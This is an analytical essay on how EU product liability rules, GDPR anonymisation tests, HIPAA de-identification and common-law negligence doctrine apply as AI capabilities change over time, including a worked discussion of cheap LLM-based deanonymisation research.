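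If courts take that approach to AI, the defence may rarely succeed. Developers already know that image-recognition systems fail on some unusual scenes. An injured person would say the defect was this known tendency to fail, while the manufacturer would say it was a specific blind spot that no available test could have revealed. The manufacturer has a fair point, since knowing that a model must have some blind spots does not help anyone find the next one, but doctors could have made much the same argument about the infected bags.

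### What the new directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December". Products that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules.

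Article 7 makes a product defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the moment when the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it never supplies any. For most products with an internet connection, the reference date therefore keeps moving forward after the sale.

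To use the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A court will probably require proof for the whole period. A manufacturer could argue that "or" lets it prove only that nobody could have found the defect at the time of sale, but this would make the words about control almost pointless, and the directive's preamble refers only to the period of control.

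Another defence in Article 11 covers defects that arise after the sale. The manufacturer cannot use it for a defect that comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control.

Article 7 also provides that a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one, including an update, is or becomes available. Without this rule, each new AI model could make its predecessors defective. An old version can still be found defective if other evidence shows that it was unsafe.

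Article 18 lets member states that notify the Commission by 9 December 2026 keep existing laws that deny the development-risk defence. They can also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the exclusion is in the public interest and proportionate to its aim. Where a state has excluded the defence, it makes no difference when the defect became discoverable.

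### One lawnmower, two accidents

Suppose a family buys a new robot lawnmower on 15 January 2027. Its AI vision system stops the blades when a person is in the way, but does not recognise a child lying in patchy shade. The manufacturer can update the software over the internet. No test that exists in 2027 would reveal the fault, but on 15 January 2029 a university publishes one that does. A neighbour bought an identical mower new on 1 December 2026, so the 1985 directive still applies to it. Assume the country allows the development-risk defence and a court finds both mowers defective.

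| Date | Event | Neighbour's mower (1985 directive) | Family's mower (2024 directive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | A mower injures a child | Defence succeeds | Defence should succeed |
| January 2029 | University publishes the test | No effect on a mower already sold | Manufacturer can now discover the fault |
| June 2029 | A mower injures another child; the manufacturer has sent no update | Defence succeeds | Defence fails |
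| Ten years after sale | Time runs out for most new claims | 1 December 2036 | 15 January 2037 |

The June 2028 cutoff is uncertain under the new directive because Article 11 does not specify when the period of control ends for this purpose. If the case comes to trial in 2030, the family's lawyer could argue that the manufacturer still controlled the mower in 2029, when the defect was discoverable. The better view is that the court must disregard technology developed after the accident, since no manufacturer can use a 2029 test to prevent an injury in 2028.

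By June 2029 the manufacturer has had five months to run the test and fix the software. Its legal position would be the same if the accident had happened the day after publication, because the defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect and allows no time to repair it. This is hard on the manufacturer, but it could at least switch the mowers off remotely or warn their owners while it worked on an update.

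If the manufacturer had shut down its update service in January 2028, it could argue that the mower left its control then, a year before anyone could have found the fault, and that the defence covers both accidents. The directive thus gives manufacturers a reason to abandon products early. A court might answer that a company that can turn its servers back on still has the ability to supply updates. Other laws also reduce the incentive. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers of connected products to deal with security flaws for at least five years. But it applies in full only to products sold from 11 December 2027, and this duty would not cover the mower's failure to recognise a child, which is not a security flaw.

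Routine updates move the reference date forward but do not extend the ten-year limit. The ten years start again only after a substantial modification. An update that turned the mower into a night-time security patrol would qualify if the manufacturer's first risk assessment had not foreseen the change and the change created a new hazard. For an injury that takes years to appear, the limit can extend to 25 years.

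### Judging old technology without hindsight

Even a court that has chosen the right date can find it hard to forget what happened later. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and asked others, who knew that the flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those judging afterwards found the same decision negligent, and an instruction to guard against hindsight made little difference. Telling jurors to imagine they are back in 2021 is therefore not enough.

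AI makes the problem worse because newer systems can re-examine old evidence. Suppose a hospital's 2026 software finds a small tumour in a 2021 scan and circles it. The tumour was there in 2021, and everyone in the courtroom can see it once it is circled, but this does not prove that a careful radiologist would have found it at the time.

One remedy is to limit the use of some later facts as evidence. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. They can still use it for other purposes, such as proving that a repair was feasible if the defendant disputes this. Article 7 of the new EU directive is similar but weaker, since a court can still consider a later update together with other evidence.

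Experts can also work without knowing the outcome. A lawyer could mix the scan with fifty others from 2021 and ask several radiologists to report on all of them, using the equipment of the time and without knowing which patient had sued. If most of them miss the tumour, the original radiologist has a good defence. This costs more than hiring one expert who knows the outcome, so it suits larger claims.

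An expert can rerun a program from 2021 if somebody has kept a copy, whereas a court cannot recreate what an anaesthetist knew in 1947. In Kneschke's case, an expert could have given the agency's terms to language models available in 2021 and counted how often they recognised the prohibition. The expert would also have to use methods from 2021, because researchers have since found ways of wording questions that get much better answers from the same model. Asking a current model what people knew in 2021 is less reliable, because its training data include what people learned afterwards.

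When companies withdraw old models, the party with the burden of proof is at a disadvantage. In Hamburg this was the photographer, and under the new directive it will be any manufacturer relying on the development-risk defence. To prepare, a manufacturer can keep each version of its software, with dated records of the tests it ran and the tests it could not yet run. A photographer can run an ordinary crawler on a website's terms today, save the result and produce it if a dispute about a download in December 2026 reaches a court in 2031.

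## Checking whether data are still anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so an organisation can keep them forever, sell them or use them for a new purpose without meeting any of the regulation's duties. It can lose that freedom as identification gets easier, even if the data have not changed.

### The identifiability test

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, in the preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available when the organisation processes the data, and technological developments.

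Storing data counts as processing, so for as long as an organisation keeps data, it must consider the technology available at the time and how that technology may develop. In a 2007 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's data protection authorities reasoned that anyone planning to keep data for ten years should ask whether the people it describes could become identifiable in the ninth year.

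A person can be identified without a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a street camera in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people on the street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but if only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, that description identifies them. Identifying someone only requires being able to tell them apart from others and so treat them differently.

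Replacing names with codes, which lawyers call pseudonymisation, does not make data anonymous for everyone, because whoever keeps the key that matches codes to names can still identify everybody in the data. It is harder to decide whether the data are anonymous for somebody who has them but not the key.

### The same data in different hands

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued his government because its websites stored visitors' IP addresses, which identify internet connections. His address changed with each connection, and only his internet provider knew who was using it at a given moment. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that such an address was still personal data for the website's operator if the operator had legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help. German law appeared to offer such means, because after a cyberattack the operator could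 ask the authorities to obtain the identifying information from the provider. The Court added that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification appears insignificant.

*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025) arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key linking the codes to the names. Some respondents complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed.

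The Court accepted that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the SRB still had a duty to tell people which recipients would get their data. That duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, which were personal data for the SRB at that point, whether or not Deloitte could later identify anyone from them.

AI makes little difference where identifying someone depends on secret information. No model can work out whom a random code refers to from the code alone, or see an internet provider's records. But Deloitte received comments as well as codes. If a shareholder had made the same unusual complaint on a public forum under their own name, an AI agent might now match the comment to the post and identify the shareholder without the key. The Court did not have to decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone, and Deloitte received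 the comments years before such agents existed.

### The Board's method

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 to update an opinion from 2014. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so details may change. Guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the authorities that impose fines are likely to apply the test.

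An imaginary engineers' association runs an online careers forum. In January 2023 it removes names, usernames and links from the posting histories of 5,000 members and gives the histories to a recruitment firm that wants to study pay.

Under the guidelines, the association first asks for whom the data should be anonymous. The association keeps the originals, so the histories remain personal data for it. The recruitment firm decides what to do with its copy, so its own ability to identify people matters. If the firm were only analysing the histories on the association's instructions, they would be personal data for the firm too, even if it could not identify anyone.

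The association then tests the data against three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person from elsewhere.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about a particular person that could affect that person's rights or interests, unless general knowledge would support the same conclusion.

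Even totals can fail the last of these. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 of that. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data to distinguish a conclusion about a person from a general pattern. Let *D* be the original dataset, *D′* the same dataset without the records of one person, John Smith, and *A* the anonymisation process. If someone can predict Smith's income equally well from *A(D′)* and from *A(D)*, the prediction cannot have come from his records, because *D′* does not contain them. If the prediction works only with *A(D)*, the published data reveal something about him.

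Data are anonymous if they meet all three criteria. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further. The forum histories fail at least two, because hardly any two engineers write the same posts, and many engineers have public professional profiles that describe the same jobs as their posts.

The guidelines offer two ways to apply the criteria. Under the simplified approach, the association ignores differences between the people who might get the data and asks whether identification is possible at all. It may then treat anonymous data as personal, but it is unlikely to make the opposite mistake. The simplified approach can demand more than the GDPR does, so a critic cannot use it to prove that the association broke the law. Under the contextual approach, the association asks what each likely holder could actually do. This follows the law more closely,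 but the association may overlook something that a holder knows or can find out. The EDPB therefore recommends a margin of safety.

The histories fail the simplified test, so the association has to take the contextual approach if it still wants to call them anonymous. Paragraph 29 of the guidelines lists what to consider: how detailed and unusual the data are, who can access them, what other information would help identify people, how much time and money it would take to obtain that information, and what technology exists or is reasonably foreseeable.

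The association's contract may prohibit the firm from identifying anyone. The EDPB gives such promises limited weight, since the parties can change or ignore them. Legislation that prohibits a method of identifying people normally rules that method out, unless there is evidence that the people concerned would break the law. The EDPB also warns against relying on a data holder's lack of motive, which is hard to prove and can change, although it considers what the identities would be worth.

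According to the EDPB, cost and time seldom stop anyone from using known identification techniques, many of which run on ordinary computers. Cost and time matter more when the information needed is scattered or hard to find. The EDPB expects AI agents to make finding that information cheaper too, at least where the sources are public.

### Identifying people for a few dollars

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) measured how cheap the search has become. The study used large language models (LLMs) to investigate anonymous accounts as a human would, by reading the posts, noting the clues and looking for a matching person.

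The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was about 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

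In a second experiment, researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They measured what share of the accounts each method could find if 99% of its answers had to be right. The older method, adapted from one that had identified Netflix customers by their film ratings, found 0.1%. Comparing summaries by meaning found 4.4%. When LLMs also picked the most likely of the hundred closest candidates and checked the choice, the share rose to 45.1%.

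Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people. People who link an account to their LinkedIn page have little reason to hide who they are, and removing the link afterwards does not remove everything they revealed. Every person in the second experiment also had an account to find. In a harder test, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match the halves, but at 99% precision they matched only 2.8%. People who wrote more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

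One test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. The researchers did not know the scientists' identities in advance, so they had to judge the matches themselves and could not fully verify them. The type of text also matters. Lermen and colleagues mention earlier work in which even the best LLMs struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

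### The careers forum at two dates

These figures make it possible to apply the identifiability test to the recruitment firm. Suppose that in January 2023 an investigator needed five hours at $60 an hour to look for one forum member, and that the name of an engineer who wants to change jobs is worth $100 to the firm. By December 2026 an agent does the search for $4, the top of the range Lermen and colleagues report. Assume also that the investigator and the agent each succeed only a tenth as often as the agent did with the Hacker News users, because forum members who expected to stay anonymous should be harder to find.

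| | January 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searching for one member | $300 | $4 |
| Cost of searching for all 5,000 | $1,500,000 | $20,000 |
| Members correctly identified | 334 | 334 |
| Cost of each correct identification | about $4,500 | about $60 |
| Value of each correct identification | $100 | $100 |

In 2023 the firm would have paid about $4,500 for something worth $100. That effort is disproportionate, so the association could reasonably treat the histories as anonymous in the firm's hands. In 2026 the firm could profit from identifying people, so the histories are probably personal data.

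The association can answer that if the agent still named the wrong person as often as in the Hacker News test, it would give about 370 wrong names along with the 334 right ones. The EDPB accepts that a technique is not effective enough if its user can only guess which results are correct. But an attacker can set the system to answer only when its confidence is very high. Suppose the firm had a suitable set of professional profiles and used the settings that reached 99% precision in the matching experiment. Even if correct matches fell to a tenth of their earlier rate and wrong ones did not fall at all, about nine in ten of the system's answers would be right.

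The earlier conclusion that the data were anonymous may also have been wrong. The EDPB regards a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If one history plainly belonged to a senior engineer whose move would earn the firm a $20,000 fee, spending $300 to search for that person made sense even in 2023. Averaging the cost across everyone in the dataset can hide a risk to one of them. The fall in cost matters most for ordinary members, whom nobody would have paid an investigator to identify.

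### When old data become personal again

Under paragraph 35 of the guidelines, data "should again be considered personal" once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the holder is accountable for what it does with them. The firm then needs a legal basis for keeping the histories, must protect them, and may have to tell the members that it has them. If it wants only pay statistics, it can calculate averages for large groups and delete the histories, but it needs a legal basis for that too.

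No authority will tell the firm when this happened. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment "good practice" rather than a duty. According to footnote 3, an organisation that found its data anonymous under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines came out "is not expected to conduct a new assessment".

The firm should still take new tools into account. Under the footnote, it need not repeat the assessment merely because the EDPB has changed its method. But whether the histories are still anonymous depends on the GDPR and on what people can do with them, not on the footnote. The footnote also recommends checking the risk periodically.

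The footnote may still protect the firm from a fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that authorities may fine an organisation under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A firm that had followed the footnote and had no sign of a new danger could argue that it was not negligent. That argument weakens once the firm, or its data protection officer, has read about experiments like those of Lermen and colleagues.

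The firm can run its own check by giving an agent a small sample of the histories and seeing whether it identifies anyone. At $4 each, testing 200 histories would cost $800. If the agent succeeded, the firm would be processing personal data, so before the test it should settle its legal basis and decide when to delete the results, which it should keep secret. Identifying anyone would show that the data are no longer anonymous, though a failure would not prove much about the other 4,800 people.

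### AI models as personal data

An AI model can contain personal data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text about real people, but the finished model consists of numbers in which nobody can look up a name. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that an LLM does not store personal data, because it holds fragments of language and the relations between them. The EDPB disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, reasoning that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract those data from it, or obtain them by asking it questions, is insignificant.

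The EDPB's approach is more convincing, because people have recovered passages of training text from models, and storing a home address as numbers does not protect the person who lives there. But a model does not contain personal data about everyone it can describe. It is applying general knowledge if it guesses that a nurse in Lyon earns an average nurse's salary, whereas the No Inference criterion fails if it gives her address because the address was in its training data. Comparing *D* and *D′* separates these cases in principle, but retraining a large model without one nurse's data would usually be far too expensive.

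Whether a model counts as anonymous can change after its release, as it did for the forum histories. A developer may test a model in 2026, find no personal data that can be extracted, and publish it for anyone to download. If a researcher finds a better way of extracting training data in 2028, companies that run their own copies may discover that they hold personal data. The developer can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

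### A fixed list of identifiers

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify health data, after which the rule no longer covers the data. One is to remove a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier relating to patients, their relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, email addresses, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and all dates about a patient except the year. The hospital or insurer must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

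The other method is a standard. A person with suitable statistical and scientific expertise must find only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis.

The list works well against the attacks its drafters anticipated. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. A hospital using the list must remove the day and month of birth and shorten or remove the postcode, which makes it much harder to identify people this way.

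The list offers less protection against software that reads ordinary text. Suppose a doctor's note describes a helicopter mechanic who restores church organs and gets migraines from the smell of varnish. The hospital can remove everything it recognises from the list, and an agent might still find the man's page about organ restoration from what remains. The last item on the list covers any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", so the man's lawyer could argue that the hospital should have removed this combination of facts. If a court agreed, hospitals would have to work out what an agent could find from each note, and the list would lose much of the certainty that makes it useful.

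The requirement about actual knowledge does not solve the problem. The US health department explained in 2012 guidance that knowing about studies of identification methods does not in itself give a hospital actual knowledge about its own data. A hospital manager who has read the results of Lermen and colleagues could therefore still release notes under the list.

An expert would have to consider the same results, and could run an agent on a sample of the notes before making a finding. But HIPAA does not require the expert's finding to have an expiry date. The 2012 guidance mentions that some experts set one because technology and the available information change. Without one, a finding from 2023 can remain in use after the attack the expert did not consider has become cheap to run.

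| Test | New release in December 2026 | Data released in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR identifiability test | Must withstand today's tools | Can become personal data again |
| HIPAA list | Same 18 kinds of identifier | Status does not change |
| HIPAA expert | Expert must consider today's tools | Status usually lasts until any expiry date |

A small clinic can follow the list without hiring a statistician, and can prove years later that it complied. But this certainty leaves patients with the risk, because the list protects them less as AI improves while the clinic's duties stay the same. The GDPR puts that risk on whoever holds the data. This is fairer to the people in the data, but a holder may learn only from a complaint that its duties have returned.

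### The proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 4(1) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the main change, quoted in Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used "by that entity". It would also not become personal for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR.

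Supporters said that the proposal only wrote the Court's case law into the regulation. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also objects to letting the EDPB, whose members enforce the law, decide how far it reaches. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that reading "personal data" too broadly uses up compliance budgets without protecting people better. That concern is fair for coded data whose holder has no realistic way of getting the key.

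The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, treats the removal of the new definition as preserving a core safeguard.

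The critics' best argument concerns the sentence about later recipients. In *SRB* the Court repeated an earlier ruling that data can indirectly become personal for the sender if the sender passes them to someone who can reasonably identify the people. The EDPB applies this whenever a transfer is reasonably likely and the sender cannot rule out that the recipient has the means to identify them. Under the Commission's wording, a company that could not identify anyone itself might treat its data as anonymous until it handed them over. Because anyone can buy AI agents, very few companies could rule out that a recipient of detailed personal writing could identify its author.

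The same agents would reduce what companies gain from the Commission's proposed change. If the recruitment firm can identify engineers for $4 each, the histories are personal data for that firm under both the present definition and the Commission's. The proposal would mostly help holders of coded figures that an agent cannot easily connect to anything on the web, such as readings from a machine.

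The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, removed both the new definition and Article 41a from its draft in February 2026. Its April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains a replacement, Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the body of the GDPR and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. Business groups from eleven countries protested against the removal in a letter (D9+ business federations, 2026).

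On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds provisions on pseudonymisation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can begin to negotiate a final text only after that. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work, has said that the definition should stay as it is (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). For now the law has not changed, and the Commission's definition looks unlikely to survive. Even if it did, whether data are personal would still depend on the means reasonably likely to be used, and holders would still have to repeat the check as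 those means improve.

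## Working out what reasonable care requires

Whether data are personal depends on what other people could do with them, while negligence depends on what a person should have done to prevent harm. American and English judges worked out much of the law of negligence in cases about boats and doctors, and lawyers now apply those cases to AI.

### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the harbour at the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale struck the next day, and two barges sank off New Jersey. According to Quimbee's case summary *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs in the area had picked up storm warnings by radio and taken shelter. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had only their crews' own radios, which did not work.

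In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York held that two tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. In his opinion, which Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever careful people in a trade already do. But he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

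Hand did not need to overrule a custom in this case, because he found "no custom at all". Some tugs had radios and others did not, and he held that the tugs with radios were right and the others "too slack". Teachers nevertheless often present the case as one in which a judge condemned an entire trade. Hand wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but Quimbee reports that a witness for the tug owner said 90% of coastal tugs had one. Both could be true if most of the sets belonged to crews.

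Many trades are now in the same position with AI, since some firms use a tool and others do not. Under *Hooper*, someone injured by a firm without the tool has to show that the tool was affordable and reliable and would have made a difference, but does not have to show that most of the firm's competitors had it. Hand found that working radios would have brought the tugs an evening forecast of "fresh to strong" winds.

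He also wrote that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost". He was writing in 1932 about a voyage in 1928, and he gave no price for either year. A defendant in a case about AI should insist on evidence of the price at the time of the accident.

Hand called the crews' radios "partly a toy" and noted that the owner neither supplied nor supervised them. Many employees now use chatbots that their employers did not buy or check. The duty in *Hooper* fell on the tugs' owner, so if a careful firm would have had such a tool, a court is unlikely to accept an employee's private subscription as enough.

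### The barge and the formula

The Learned Hand test comes from a later case about a barge. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had left 21 hours earlier.

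In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the court had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand explained that no general rule could settle when a barge needs someone aboard, because the answer depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it would then cause (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if B < PL.

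Hand did not put numbers into his formula. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether someone also had to be aboard at night, and thought local custom might decide that.

An imaginary hospital shows how the formula applies to AI. Each year, two of its patients suffer serious harm from drugs that doctors should not have combined, at an average loss of $200,000 each. An AI system that checks every prescription would prevent half of this loss, or $200,000 a year. Its cost includes $5 of pharmacists' time for each alert. The system produces 20,000 alerts in 2024, 16,000 in 2025 and 4,000 in 2026, as it gets better at ignoring harmless combinations.

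| Year | Subscription | Time spent on alerts | Total cost (B) | Loss prevented (PL) | Negligent to go without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $180,000 | $100,000 | $280,000 | $200,000 | No |
| 2025 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $170,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| 2026 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

The result also depends on what the hospital already does, so two hospitals can have different duties in the same year. If a hospital has older software that prevents 40% of the harm, the AI system adds only 10 percentage points, worth $40,000 a year. The hospital would not have to buy it for $50,000 in 2026 unless it could then cancel the older software and save the $10,000 difference.

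Real cases seldom supply such figures. Hand warned in *Moisan v. Loftus*, two years after *Carroll Towing*, that it is rarely possible to measure these factors. The formula still helps identify what a dispute is about. In the hospital's case, the lawyers would probably argue less about the subscription than about how many alerts are false and how much harm the system prevents.

### When doctors set their own standard

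English courts give doctors more protection than Hand gave tug owners. In 1954 John Bolam fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave him without a muscle relaxant or physical restraint. Doctors then disagreed about whether either was necessary. Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat* (2023) sets out the test from his case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent for following a practice that "a responsible body of medical opinion" accepts as proper.

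That body of opinion need not be a majority. In *Hooper*, some owners' use of radios helped the court fault those who had none. Under *Bolam*, a respectable minority of doctors who still work without an AI tool can protect every other doctor who does the same. A requirement to use the tool therefore comes late, though it may come suddenly once no respectable body of doctors still defends the old practice.

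The House of Lords limited this protection in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge can reject expert opinion that is not "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). Timms' *Clinical Negligence* explains that the opinion must have a logical basis, and that it will "very seldom" be right for a judge to find that it has none. The hospital won because its expert had weighed a small risk of respiratory failure against an invasive procedure.

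*Bolitho* drew on two older cases in which a profession had knowingly taken grave risks and the defence had failed. In one of them, *Hucks v Cole* (1968), Lord Justice Sachs thought courts should look especially hard at such a practice if the risk was easy and cheap to avoid. This reasoning gives a patient the best chance of arguing that a doctor should have used AI. An expert who defends going without a tool has a logical basis if they have read its trials and doubt that they apply to the hospital's patients, but may not have one if their only reason is that nobody at the hospital has ever used it.

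The *Bolam* test also affects what doctors have to tell patients. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient with chest pains because she did not think them appropriate. The Court held that professional practice determines which alternatives are reasonable enough to discuss. So if responsible doctors do not yet regard an AI second opinion as a reasonable option, a doctor need not mention it to the patient.

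### A cheap test for glaucoma

One American court reached the opposite conclusion. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors since 1959. In 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease.

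The Washington Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), without leaving the question to a jury. Justice Hunter quoted *Hooper* and reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, while the loss of sight was grave and irreversible. If a court valued that loss at $500,000, a risk of one in 25,000 would make the test worth up to $20 per patient.

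That sum leaves out the cost of following up false alarms. If 2% of healthy patients had high readings and each needed $300 of further tests, the cost would rise by $6 per patient. Hunter wrote that the test involved no judgment and would certainly detect the disease. But five years later the same court heard evidence that pressure in the early stages can swing between normal and dangerous within 24 hours. A tool that looks conclusive to judges may be much less so in a clinic, which is a good reason for caution about similar rulings on AI.

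Three judges agreed with the result in *Helling* but not with the reasoning. They thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. They would have made the doctors pay without finding them at fault because, of the two sides, only the doctors could have prevented the loss.

State legislators tried to reverse *Helling* in 1975. Their first draft would have measured doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final text used the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), Justice Horowitz wrote for the court that *Helling* still applied, because ophthalmologists plainly possessed the skill to give simple tests even if they did not routinely give them. Two judges dissented on this point, quoting a committee report to show that the legislators had meant to restore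 the old law. A later statute referred to a "reasonably prudent" provider, and according to LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*, the court read that wording as confirming *Helling*.

The choice between "practiced" and "possessed" could decide a case about AI. Most radiologists could quickly learn to use a screening program, whether or not their hospitals have bought one. Drafters who want the standard to change only as fast as professional practice does should therefore refer to what the profession does.

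Few courts outside Washington followed *Helling*, but American law has been moving away from strict reliance on custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement of medical malpractice that gives courts more room to find an accepted practice unreasonable.

### Is it negligent to go without AI?

Froomkin and colleagues predicted that superior machine diagnosis would become the legal standard of care, but Berz argued that superior performance is not enough. Breast cancer screening is a good place to test the prediction because researchers have studied AI there in a large randomised trial.

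The Swedish MASAI trial divided about 106,000 women between the usual system, in which two radiologists read each scan, and a system in which AI highlighted suspicious areas and decided which scans needed a second reader. With AI, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

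Under Hand's formula, these results make it hard for a screening service to justify not using AI. If the software saves more in radiologists' time than it costs, B is below zero, and almost any benefit to patients justifies using it. But a woman suing over a missed cancer must also prove that the software would have changed her own result. Screening found about 74% of cancers without AI and 81% with it. If AI-supported screening finds every cancer that two radiologists find, plus seven more in every hundred, it would catch about a quarter of the 26 that they miss. A one-in-four chance does not prove that it would probably have caught hers. She would need more specific evidence, such as a test of the program on her original scan.

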